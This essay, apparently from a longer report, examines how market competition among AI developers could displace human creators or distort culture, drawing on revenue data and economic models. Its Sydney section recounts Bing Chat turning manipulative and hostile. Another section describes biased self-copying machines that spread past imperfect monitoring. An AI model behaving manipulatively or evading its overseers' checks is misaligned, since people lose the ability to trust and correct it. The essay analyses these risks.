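# Market incentives and the cultural effects of advanced AI

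## Who makes culture, who pays for it, and what AI developers compete for

Cultural production is the making of stories, music, images, films, games and ideas, and the passing on of the skills and values behind them. For most of history, people did this work themselves. Tools such as the printing press and the video camera helped, but people still had to supply the ideas. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request, can now do parts of the work alone. Several companies hope to build human-level AI, which would perform about as well as people across most cognitive tasks, including creative ones. Researchers disagree about whether competition among those companies would be good or bad for culture, and the answer depends a good deal on who pays whom.

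Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use a broader idea of culture than the arts, one that includes beliefs, practices and values. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, is about how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. It treats each belief, practice or value as a cultural variant that competes with rival ideas or habits and spreads as people copy it. On this view, AI's cultural effects include what people come to admire and believe, as well as who earns a living from songs.

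Competition could cause two harms. Displacement means that people make less culture, earn less from it, or reach fewer people with it because AI output takes their place. Distortion means that what culture contains or rewards changes to serve sellers or AI systems at people's expense, even if people still make it. The mobile game Gossip Harbor shows the difference. AdExchanger's *Amazon Can’t Quit ChatGPT; Manipulative Mobile Game Ads Win* (November 2026) describes the game's AI-generated advertisements, which show child neglect, animal abuse, and a mother and daughter freezing in a collapsing shelter. The game now takes in more each month than Candy Crush, which earns roughly $100 million. If its publisher used to pay animators for such advertisements and has stopped, the animators have been displaced, whatever the advertisements show. Attracting players by frightening them is distortion,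 and would be even if human animators had made the advertisements.

### How the money moves

Three groups take part in the business of culture. AI developers build the models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini and the AI Mode of its search engine. Platforms such as Spotify, Netflix and Amazon's bookshop distribute works, and their rankings largely determine which works people find. Human creators write, perform, draw and film. The groups overlap (Google also owns YouTube), and money moves between them and their customers in five main ways.

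| Payment | Who pays whom | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Audiences and businesses pay developers or platforms | Customers who stay |
| Usage fees | Businesses and programmers pay developers | The amount of AI output they order |
| Advertising | Advertisers pay developers or platforms | Attention, and the purchases that follow |
| Royalties | Platforms and publishers pay creators, often through a label or agent | Plays, views and sales |
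| Training licences | Developers pay the owners of large catalogues | The usefulness of the catalogue for building models |

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. In its October 2026 prospectus, summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company says it expects these fees to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". Customers use Claude for tasks such as coding, research and analysis. The company also sells subscriptions such as Pro and Max, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

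OpenAI depends more on the general public. In March 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that quarter's revenue based on a single unnamed source.

ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the business at $1 billion a year by the end of August. In early December Friar gave a figure of $3 billion, but she based it on a single day's revenue, from Cyber Monday, and warned against overselling it, as Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. An outside estimate from the research firm AdClarity is probably a better guide to an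 ordinary month. It put spending on ChatGPT advertisements at $116.6 million in October, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), or about $1.4 billion over a year. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November. But it is spreading quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. Only people on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan see the advertisements, according to *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

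Google has more to protect, since it already sells over $80 billion of advertising a quarter. Its executives told investors in October 2026 that AI Mode had been earning less from advertisements than they would like, and Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%* quotes their plan to put advertisements into more AI answers. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes the company extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to users' follow-up questions. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) to keep Claude free of advertising.

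Human creators are the last to receive most of these payments. A music streaming service typically sets aside part of its income and divides it among rights holders by their share of plays, so a popular new track leaves less for everyone else. AI developers also pay for licences. News Corp, for instance, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. Such deals pay whoever owns the rights, which is often a company rather than the person who did the writing or drawing. Courts are still deciding when a developer needs permission at all.

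Developers compete for both office budgets and people's free time, and it isn't clear which will matter more. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, expect entertainment to become a primary business for the large AI companies. They reason that selling productivity tools may not earn back the enormous sums these companies have spent, but that the entertainment industries are big enough to do so. Their rough annual figures include $20 billion for music streaming, $90 billion for publishing, $190 billion for short video, and $450 billion for games and other interactive media.

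AI developers are under pressure to find revenue. OpenAI alone has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). But events in 2026 have mostly gone against the forecast. Kommers and Holtzman's leading example was Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, for which Disney had agreed to license its characters. OpenAI closed the app in March as it retreated from what it called side quests and concentrated on coding tools and business customers.

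Advertising supports a weaker form of the forecast, because it gives developers a reason to want people's attention, though how strong a reason is debatable. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a place where people arrive with a goal, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An advertisement shown beside such a question is more like a search advertisement than a television commercial, since it earns money when someone buys, even after a short conversation. Google's follow-up advertisements do give it at least a small incentive to encourage longer conversations. Developers that charge usage fees can also still be involved in making culture, because the customer paying for each batch of output may be a bank or a company that makes frightening advertisements for mobile games.

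### What AI systems can make

By January 2026, when Kommers and Holtzman surveyed the field, every major medium had AI-generated work that some people chose to spend time on. An AI-generated country song had topped a US Billboard chart. Google's NotebookLM could turn documents into a conversational podcast. Neuro-sama, an AI character that chats and sings on the streaming site Twitch, was for a while the site's most popular channel, with 165,268 paying subscribers. Google's Nano Banana generated images, and Meta's Vibes offered AI-made video. Kommers and Holtzman also thought it increasingly unclear whether the median reader still preferred stories by people, but they based this on a magazine essay, and it is the least well supported of these examples.

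These examples show that AI works can be popular, but they don't establish quality. Curiosity may explain part of a chart position, and a Twitch character has the appeal of a novelty act. But AI works don't have to match the best human work to spread. Kulveit and colleagues observed in early 2025 that people were already adopting AI stories, songs and pictures because they were cheap and could be tailored to one person's taste. Developers have released stronger models since January 2026, so the survey is best treated as a minimum.

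### Substitutes, side effects and the length of the day

Economists call two goods substitutes if people who get more of one want less of the other, as with tea and coffee. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with printers and ink. An AI image generator can be both. A café owner who uses one to make a poster doesn't need to hire an illustrator, but an illustrator who uses the same program to try twenty colour schemes may sell more posters than before. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI is the first technology with the potential to replace human thought in every role it has in culture, whereas earlier inventions only assisted it. Their claim is about where the technology could end up, as today's tools replace human thought in some uses and assist it in others.

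An external cost is one that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the noise of a party on the neighbours. Suppose a man spends almost nothing to generate two hundred cookbooks and put them on sale, hoping a few will sell. Everyone who wants a good cookbook now has two hundred more to sort through, and neither he nor the developer whose system he used compensates them for the time.

AI developers also compete for people's attention, which is limited by the hours in a day even when incomes rise. Someone with two free hours in the evening who spends thirty minutes on an AI-made serial has ninety minutes left for everything else. Those thirty minutes may come from a human-made drama, but they may also come from another AI product or from sleep. Some activities also overlap, such as listening to music while cooking. We can therefore learn little about the effect on human creators from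 the number of people who use AI for fun unless we also know what those people gave up.

### The argument in four steps

With these ideas in hand, the case for worrying about competition can be short:

1. AI works are cheap to make.
2. They win some of the audience's time.
3. A developer that holds back loses users to one that does not.
4. So no developer can protect human culture alone.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about society as a whole. They expect that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually be displaced by those who give in.

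A hypothetical case illustrates the last two steps. Two chatbot companies have 100 million users each, and either could add a feature that writes endless personalised novels. If neither adds it, each keeps its 100 million. If only one does, 20 million users switch to it, leaving it with 120 million and its rival with 80 million. If both do, each still has 100 million, but readers now spend some of their evenings on machine-written novels. Each company is better off adding the feature whatever its rival does, because it has 120 million users instead of 100 million if the rival leaves the feature out, and 100 million instead of 80 million if the rival adds it. Both therefore add it, and neither gains users. The novelists' lost readers are an external cost that appears in neither company's accounts. The argument assumes that some users will switch to get the feature, so it fails if users don't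 care about it or prefer a company that leaves it out.

People who expect displacement accept all four steps and also assume that the time people spend on AI works will come mainly from time they now spend on human works. There is decent evidence that people already spend some time on AI. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, cited by Kommers and Holtzman, 73% had used AI companions (chatbots that play a character or a friend), and the most common reason they gave was entertainment. The survey doesn't show whether that time came mainly from time spent on human works.

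Those who fear distortion rely much less on the claim about audience time, because human creators could keep every listener they have and still start making whatever a ranking system or an advertiser rewards. They say that developers and platforms compete to hold people's attention rather than to publish more, and that a developer that declines to use a manipulative technique loses users to one that adopts it.

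Defenders of markets doubt two parts of the argument. They doubt that AI works will take much of audiences' time away from human works, because audiences may pay extra for work by a person and creators can use AI to complement their own work. They also doubt that restraint loses users. Anthropic's refusal of advertising offers them weak support. By the Wall Street Journal's account, the company still has higher revenue than OpenAI and smaller losses, but it earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use, so forgoing advertising costs it far less than it would cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users to support.

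Few people dispute that AI text and pictures are cheap to produce. Whether video is cheap is less clear, since one estimate put the cost of running Sora at about $15 million a day. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more general objection that forecasts in which people gradually lose influence, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls short of human level, AI works might stay cheap but never take up more than a modest share of anyone's leisure time.

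The conclusion leaves room for developers to do together what none of them can do alone, and at least one developer already reasons this way about a different danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most advanced models by itself and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. People who accept the argument about culture tend to want the same kind of remedy, a rule or payment that binds every developer. Defenders of markets reject the argument's earlier steps and see less need for such a remedy.

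## The case that competition will displace human creators

Rival chatbot companies may each have good reason to offer endless personalised novels, but displacement also depends on how many readers want them. Anyone who argues that AI will displace human creators has to explain why audiences would move to AI works in large numbers, and why the move wouldn't stop once AI had taken the cheapest end of the market.

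### What draws audiences to AI

Kulveit and colleagues think AI will attract people by offering company as well as cheap, tailored works. Few people can get unlimited patience and affection from friends or family, but a chatbot can supply something like it at any hour. Some people already have AI romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to provide mentoring, therapy and teaching on a scale that human professionals couldn't match, and they think people will use these services even where each session is worse than one with a human.

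This matters for culture because people pick up much of their taste in conversation. A teenager who would once have heard about bands from an older cousin may now ask a chatbot. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a later paper on the same theme, counts AI's success in the market for stories and music as one kind of displacement, but describes the loss of human conversation partners as the most profound kind, because people form and revise their values by talking to one another.

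Slow social defences add to the pressure. People took decades to become wary of spam email and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler versions of these hazards, including convincing fake videos and very appealing digital partners, before people have learned to handle them. The delay could also hurt creators, because a town's residents might realise they would rather keep their illustrators only after the illustrators have found other jobs.

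Finally, network effects make something more useful to each person as more people use it. If most discussion and entertainment runs through AI systems, a person who avoids them misses out. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. The comparison fits AI that helps people find or discuss culture better than it fits personalised stories, because a novel written for one reader gives her nothing to discuss with her friends. A human-made series that many people are watching has an advantage over such a novel, so network effects could favour AI as a guide to culture while protecting some of the human works it recommends.

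### Flourishing on the margins

Human culture could grow and still lose most of its influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Suppose people make 1,000 films a year and AI makes none. Ten years later, people make 2,000 and AI makes 98,000. Human film-making has doubled, but its share has fallen to 2%. They describe a future in which human creators work in niche markets or direct AI systems that do most of the making. Some may also write for AI readers, much as people now make videos to suit a recommendation algorithm.

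They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, share knowledge online and build stronger ties between tribes, yet these cultures remain marginal within modern states. The example shows that a culture can be both vibrant and marginal. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest and dispossession, not because audiences switched to cheaper alternatives.

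Human creators could also make a small share of all output without being displaced. If almost nobody watches the 98,000 AI films, human film-makers may keep their whole audience. Kulveit and colleagues grant that relative disempowerment isn't obviously bad in itself. They worry that people would find it harder to steer culture away from harmful ideas and habits, but that concern belongs mainly to the case about distortion.

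People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues. An illustrator might lose a contract to another illustrator who uses AI to work four times as fast. The number of employed illustrators would then fall only if clients didn't order enough extra pictures to offset the higher speed.

### If people stop learning the craft

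Creators might also lose ground because fewer people learn to create. When people expect a machine to take over a task, workers and employers have less reason to invest in the skill, even before the machine can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes how human ability itself could collapse. He presents this as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that is unlikely but worth preparing for. He points out that forecasts usually measure AI against a fixed human standard. If people become less skilled, AI could reach human level sooner, and with less improvement than those forecasts require.

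His example comes from programming competitions. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant, and its 2023 successor beat 85% of entrants. A school student who reads about these results is less likely to learn to code. If enough students react this way, the same program might beat 95% of the next cohort without getting any better. Firms then use it more, it improves with use, and the cohort after that has even less reason to learn.

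Carvalho describes three other ways the decline can reinforce itself. Practising one skill often helps with another, so letting AI do the groundwork can weaken abilities that seem unrelated to it. He notes that historians start in archives and biologists in laboratories, and doubts that they could supervise research or have good ideas without that training. Illustrators may depend on life drawing in the same way. People also learn from their peers, so when some give up, even the talented people around them learn less. Finally, people learn patience and diligence from role models. If nobody in a town earns a living from music, a child there has no local example of ten years' practice leading to a career.

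Carvalho cites as precedents the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the damage that colonialism did to Indigenous societies. These show that a society can lose skills it has had for centuries. But colonial governments confiscated land, took children, and directly attacked religious and economic practices. Showing that a cheap and useful tool could have a similar effect requires a further argument.

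Two economic models provide part of this case. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to their community's knowledge. Good AI advice gives people less reason to make that effort. If effort responds strongly enough to this weaker incentive and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge in the model can eventually vanish, even though everyone still gets high-quality personal advice.

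*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to adapt as something people build by exploring and experimenting. Below a critical amount of exploration, this ability falls to a low level and stays there, even if people later stop using AI. The result reverses when AI complements exploration, as it might for an illustrator who uses it to try out colour schemes. The model is about work and knowledge in general, and it does not show whether that kind of use will dominate in the arts.

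Beginners could lose their training even if they still want to learn. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI removes the routine tasks that junior workers learn from, and proposes simulated practice as a replacement. Employers do have some reason to preserve workers' skills. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping a worker involved can lower output today but leaves the firm with someone who can step in when the AI fails. That is a good reason to keep pilots in practice, but a weaker one for commercial illustrators, because a client can throw away a bad poster and order another.

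If Carvalho's first step is right, students should be leaving fields where they expect AI to outcompete people. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% of American students surveyed in October 2025 said they had changed their field of study because of AI. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and some may have moved towards AI rather than away from it.

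Enrolment records are better evidence, but they are mixed. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of enrolment in 2025–26. Computer programming and computer science both shrank by over a tenth that year, whereas engineering and healthcare gained about 3% on average. *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, also reports a fall in computer science, but finds that enrolment across the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher than in 2017. The two analyses disagree partly over engineering, which Eckhardt and Goldschlag count as highly exposed and the Goldman analysis treats as relatively safe.

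There is less evidence about the arts. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 54% of humanities students in the Gallup survey had seriously considered changing majors because of AI, compared with 70% of technology students. Falling enrolment in arts courses wouldn't by itself show that AI is deterring students. Australian Photography's *Creative arts enrolments crater as policies begin to bite* describes a decline in Australia that began in 2018, before generative AI was widely available, and sped up after the government raised fees for arts degrees in 2021.

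Apart from personal accounts, there is hardly any evidence for the loss of role models. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), one illustrator said that many younger artists were giving up because they saw no future in art. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professionals, recruited largely through artists' online networks, and acknowledge that the topic may have attracted people with strong negative views.

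Better tests of the first step are under way or planned. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, a randomised study running from June to December 2026, gives participants information about AI and checks whether their preferred fields change. *Adapting to AI*, a planned experiment, will link such information to university students' actual records. Even a clear effect on course choices would not show whether people's skills had declined.

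### Why better work can lose to cheaper work

Human creators could lose most of their buyers even if their skills held up. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains how, using a model of a market in which works differ only in quality and buyers vary widely in how much they care about it. Each improvement costs a person more than the last, while AI can improve a work at a low, steady cost up to a quality ceiling. "Non-convex" refers to the resulting kink in the cost of quality. A work just below the ceiling is very cheap to make, while only a person can make one just above it, at a much higher cost.

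As an example with invented numbers, suppose that all works sell at cost. A work of quality q costs q²/2 if a person makes it and 0.1q + 0.2 if AI does, and AI can't make works above quality 4. A work of quality 4 then costs 8 if a person makes it and 0.6 if AI does.

Now take a buyer who values each unit of quality at t. If she buys from a person, she chooses quality t, because beyond that point extra quality costs more than it is worth to her. The work is worth t² to her and costs t²/2, so she gains t²/2. If she buys from AI, she takes the best it can make and gains 4t − 0.6. Human work is the better deal if t²/2 is greater than 4t − 0.6, which happens when t is above about 7.85. (It also happens when t is below about 0.15, but those buyers want works of almost no quality and gain about a hundredth of a unit at most.)

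| Value of each unit of quality (t) | Gain from human work | Gain from AI with ceiling 4 | Gain from AI with ceiling 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 18 | 23.4 | 35.2 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| 12 | 72 | 47.4 | 71.2 |

The buyer in the second row used to pay a person 18 for a work of quality 6. She switches to AI even though it can't make anything that good, because a work of quality 4 for 0.6 leaves her better off. Buyers who stay with human work choose quality of about 7.85 or more, so nothing sells between 4 and 7.85. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow". Many of the people who lose their buyers make work that is clearly better than AI's.

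If the AI ceiling rises to 6, buyers prefer human work only if t is at least about 11.87. The gap between the ceiling and that threshold widens from 3.8 units to about 5.9. The buyer in the third row leaves an artist whose work is 50% better than anything AI can make.

How many buyers switch to AI depends on their tastes, which nobody has measured in these units. If values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 77% of buyers choose AI when its ceiling is 4. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, about 39% do. The same technology could therefore take most of the market for stock photographs, say, but much less of the market for portraits.

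In Zhang and Zhang's model, the least skilled creators leave the market, those in the middle adopt AI, and the most skilled continue to work without it. AI makes all adopters' work the same quality, so the creators in the middle stay in the market but no longer earn extra for their skill.

Human-level AI would remove the ceiling on the quality of AI work, or at least raise it to about the level of the best human work. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) already models AI content that can be better or worse than human content. If the example above had no ceiling, AI could match any human work of quality above about 0.74 at a lower cost, and human creators would have almost nothing left to sell.

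That conclusion depends on AI staying cheap as it improves. If the best AI films took enormous amounts of computing, people might still make some films for less money. It also depends on buyers caring only about quality, but some may pay extra for work made by a person, and others may want a different kind of work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that most research in its area ranks works from better to worse, and instead models AI and human works as different types that suit different tastes. A listener who prefers a rough local band to a polished AI song may still do so however good the AI song becomes. Even if people could no longer make a living from singing or drawing, they would still do both for pleasure.

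AI may also depend on the creators it displaces. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), the quality of AI content depends partly on the human work used to train it, and falls when the creators of that work leave. Zhang and Zhang leave this out. In the example, if the ceiling fell from 6 back to 4, buyers with a t between 7.85 and 11.87 would return to human creators. This dependence could limit displacement, but probably not by much, because developers can keep training on old works after their creators have quit. The loss of creators would matter most for new styles and subjects.

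### How many creators would survive

Zhang and Zhang put numbers on their argument in two ways, and the results are very different. They first compare the market before and after AI arrives, without following creators through the change. Before AI, 14.4% of consumers buy human work at a price of 2.32. Afterwards 12.8% buy it at 2.00, so human creators' total revenue falls by about 23%. AI sells to another 35.4%, and most of these people bought nothing before. This is a fairly mild form of displacement, in which AI mainly brings in new customers. (One of the paper's figures here must be wrong. It gives the fall in the average price as 72.3%, but its own prices and market shares imply about 42%.)

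A simulation of the change then runs for 200 periods, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. AI work costs 5% as much as human work, and its quality can reach at most 65% of the human level. In each period a creator can carry on, learn new skills, adopt AI or quit, and those who run out of savings have to leave. The number of active creators falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, then recovers to nine, or about 18% of the original 50. The survivors have shifted from technical skill towards creative skill.

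The simulation illustrates a danger that the simple comparison leaves out. AI cuts creators' income at once, but they need a long time to learn new skills. Some who could have earned a living in the eventual market may run out of money before they adapt. Savings or temporary support could therefore greatly increase the number who stay in the profession.

But we can't use the simulation to predict how many that will be. Zhang and Zhang chose its settings so that some human creators, but not all, would survive, which they call a "Goldilocks" calibration. Their search program favoured higher human survival, penalised settings in which human creators quickly died out, and aimed for a target level of AI adoption. The 18% is typical of the settings that passed this search, and Zhang and Zhang didn't test it against what has happened to real creators.

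The search also covered the rate at which AI gains creative skill. From a range of 0.005 to 0.05, it returned 0.010, a tenth of the rate for technical skill. Creative work is a refuge for humans in the simulation largely because AI learns it so slowly, but human-level AI would by definition match humans at it.

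## The case that competition will distort culture

Three arguments suggest that competition will distort culture even if human creators keep their audiences. One comes from evolutionary theory, one from a mathematical model of machines that copy themselves, and one from the economics of broadcasting. None relies on the others, so a good reply to one may not answer the other two.

### Ideas that no longer need people

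Some culture spreads because it benefits people, as a good recipe does, and some because it frightens them into copying it, as a chain letter does. Both kinds need people to pass them on, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has kept harmful culture within limits. Useful culture, such as a craft skill or a way of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that had it did well. Culture that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. People have also steered culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and moderation.

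These limits were always loose. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, which crippled the girls but didn't destroy the communities that did it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was imperfect and claim only that it made the worst cases unlikely to last, because an idea that destroyed its followers had no one left to spread it.

AI could remove that limit. Once AI systems write works, choose which ones to show and pass them on, a variant can spread because those systems can easily process or repeat it, whatever its effect on people. A doctrine that ruined its human followers could still persist in AI output.

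Speed is a separate danger that would remain even if every work still had to please people. A pamphleteer might have tried three versions of a conspiracy theory in a year, while an AI system could try thousands in a day and keep whichever version people share most. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of testing to produce more polarising political stories and better ways of exploiting people's biases, and to push aside customs that took centuries to balance competing interests. But fast search can also find good things. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that discoveries such as Move 37, a surprising move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016, can enrich human thinking.

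Kulveit and colleagues call the extreme end of this process absolute disempowerment. Unlike relative disempowerment, it leaves people with no useful part in making culture and no benefit from it. Works and ideas might change too quickly for anyone to follow. Networks of AI systems might carry rival ideologies and use people as resources in conflicts those people barely understand. In the most extreme version, AI systems exchange culture mainly with each other, and the culture that reaches people serves to manage their behaviour.

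The most direct reply to the worry that culture will drift away from people is that people pay for it. They buy the subscriptions and the advertised goods, so a work that nobody wants earns nothing. Culture can drift away only to the extent that AI systems become its audience and control money or computing power of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to control a growing share of the economy, but the worst of their cultural scenario then depends on that economic prediction. The reply is much weaker against the worry about exploitation, because frightening advertisements like Gossip Harbor's still depend on human players.

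### What the Sydney persona shows

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a variant suited to machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a personality that called itself Sydney, which was moody, defensive about its identity and at times manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust their commercial products to prevent this.

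The Sydney case does show how a pattern can travel from one company's AI to another's through public discussion. But it is poor evidence that a variant can spread without people, because Sydney spread when people found it funny or alarming enough to share. Models can easily imitate Sydney, but a few lines of prompting will also make them talk like Sherlock Holmes, so this may show only that the training data contain plenty of examples. The developers who suppressed Sydney also exercised the kind of deliberate control that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the actual harms were small. A habit that passed between models without any user asking for it, and kept returning after developers tried to remove it, would be much better evidence.

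### Breeding AI as people breed dogs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves. *The Selfish Machine* replies that natural selection is a poor guide here, because people with foresight decide which systems to keep. Wolves became dogs because people favoured the tame ones, and developers can likewise favour docile and obedient AI. It argues that even a ruthless market needn't reward selfish systems, but concedes that AI could gravely endanger human societies if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

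The comparison with animal breeding is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will pursue their own interests, but a weaker reply to the fear that they will distort culture, because breeders select for what buyers want. Pugs are docile, but many struggle to breathe because buyers like flat faces. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI system will make a frightening advertisement for any customer who asks for one.

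*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes another way to resist comparing AI with living things. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors regard large models as a social technology, closer to markets or the printing press than to agents. If so, it makes little sense to ask what would benefit an AI system, but we can still ask which works the technology favours, since a printing press also changes what people write.

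Breeders must also be able to observe the traits they are selecting for. A shepherd can tell which dogs bite, but a firm that buys an AI system may not know how the system behaves.

### Machines that favour machines

In standard models of competition, prices lead even selfish firms to use resources efficiently. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) used an economic model to study whether that still holds when firms use AI that helps to make more AI. The model is about production in general, but we can think of its consumer goods as songs and films.

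Firms in the model use machines and a limited supply of electricity. Each machine is used up in production, so it must make one replacement to keep the number of machines steady. Its software determines how many copies of itself it makes first, and the rest of its output goes to people. The owner can choose only how much electricity to give it.

Suppose the usual amount of electricity lets a machine produce 3 units of output, and a new machine counts as one unit. An efficient machine makes 1 copy of itself and 2 units of goods. A software error then creates a few biased machines, which make 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. Buyers who can't tell them apart pay the same price for both and give them the same electricity. The biased machines multiply by 1.1 each round, while the efficient ones only replace themselves. If one machine in a thousand is biased at the start, about one in ten will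 be after fifty rounds.

Owners have no reason to stop this. If a machine and a unit of goods sell for the same price, the owner of a biased machine sells 0.1 fewer units of goods but 0.1 more machines, and so earns the same amount. Further errors can produce machines with a stronger bias, which spread even faster. When buyers know nothing about the software, the model's only stable outcome is that each machine gets just enough electricity to replace itself and people get no goods.

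Competition can prevent this if buyers read the software perfectly and pay less for biased machines. Suppose a machine makes 1.5 copies of itself, and nobody will pay for it or its copies. In the example above, electricity costs 2, because competition leaves the owner of an efficient machine with no profit. The biased machine would produce only 1.5 units of goods from that electricity, so its owner would lose 0.5. Giving it less electricity makes things worse, because it makes its copies before any goods. The owner does best to switch it off, and the bias dies out.

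Transparency makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because buyers also have to act on what they know. The model has another equilibrium in which buyers can identify every machine but still pay the same price for all of them, which allows biased machines to spread.

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies between full knowledge and none. Before buying a machine, a firm sees an imperfect count of how many copies the machine's parent made. Suppose the count can be wrong by up to 0.5, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. An efficient machine makes 1 copy, so a count above 1.5 proves that the parent is not efficient. A machine that makes 1.1 copies produces such a count only 2% of the time. Even if buyers then destroy all its offspring, it leaves 1.1 × 0.98, or about 1.08, copies on average, so it spreads.

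Better measurement makes it possible to detect that machine, but not always subtler ones. If the largest possible error falls to 0.05, a machine that makes 1.002 copies still goes undetected 99.92% of the time, so it leaves about 1.001 copies on average, enough to spread slowly. As the bias shrinks, the chance of detection falls much faster than the advantage in copying. Ely and Szentes conclude that without perfect transparency, people end up consuming nothing.

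That conclusion is too strong, because the proof works only if measurement errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. Suppose instead that every error up to 0.05 is equally likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is then detected 10% of the time. If buyers reject its offspring whenever that happens, it leaves only 1.01 × 0.9, or about 0.91, copies on average and dies out. Markets can therefore stop biased machines from spreading even with imperfect information, provided that even a small bias is likely enough to be detected.

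The assumption that owners control only the electricity is also open to question, since real developers can retrain, delete or replace a system. Ely and Szentes consider the power to unplug machines a generous assumption, and they argue that more sophisticated machines would only have more ways to spread. But a developer that can correct errors directly has a defence that the model leaves out. The model describes the future better if people hand error correction to AI as well.

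A film studio might come close to these conditions. Suppose it uses an AI system to write scripts and to advise on which AI system to buy next, and the system slightly favours scripts that similar systems can easily produce. If the studio loses one viewer in five hundred as a result, nobody will notice the loss amid normal variation in audience size. The bias could grow over many purchases, even though neither the studio's managers nor its viewers wanted it.

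### Three channels and one kind of programme

People worried about what competition for audiences does to culture long before AI. Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, complained that films, radio and magazines formed a uniform system that made everything alike. They preferred the phrase "culture industry" to "mass culture" because they didn't believe such works arose from the public's own wishes.

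Rivalry could cause this sort of sameness, though it is natural to blame it on having too few owners. The economist Peter Steiner showed how in *Program Patterns and Preferences, and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting* (1952). Brenner's *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes* sets out Steiner's assumptions: programmes are free, each station wants as many listeners as possible, stations that offer the same kind of programme share its audience equally, and people who can't get their favourite kind switch off.

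The same reasoning applies to television. Suppose 700 viewers want crime drama (A), 200 want comedy (B) and 100 want gardening (C). Advertisers pay the same amount for each viewer.

| Number of channels | Rival owners show | Viewers served | One owner shows | Viewers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 700 | A | 700 |
| 2 | A, A | 700 | A, B | 900 |
| 3 | A, A, A | 700 | A, B, C | 1,000 |
| 4 | A, A, A, B | 900 | A, B, C | 1,000 |

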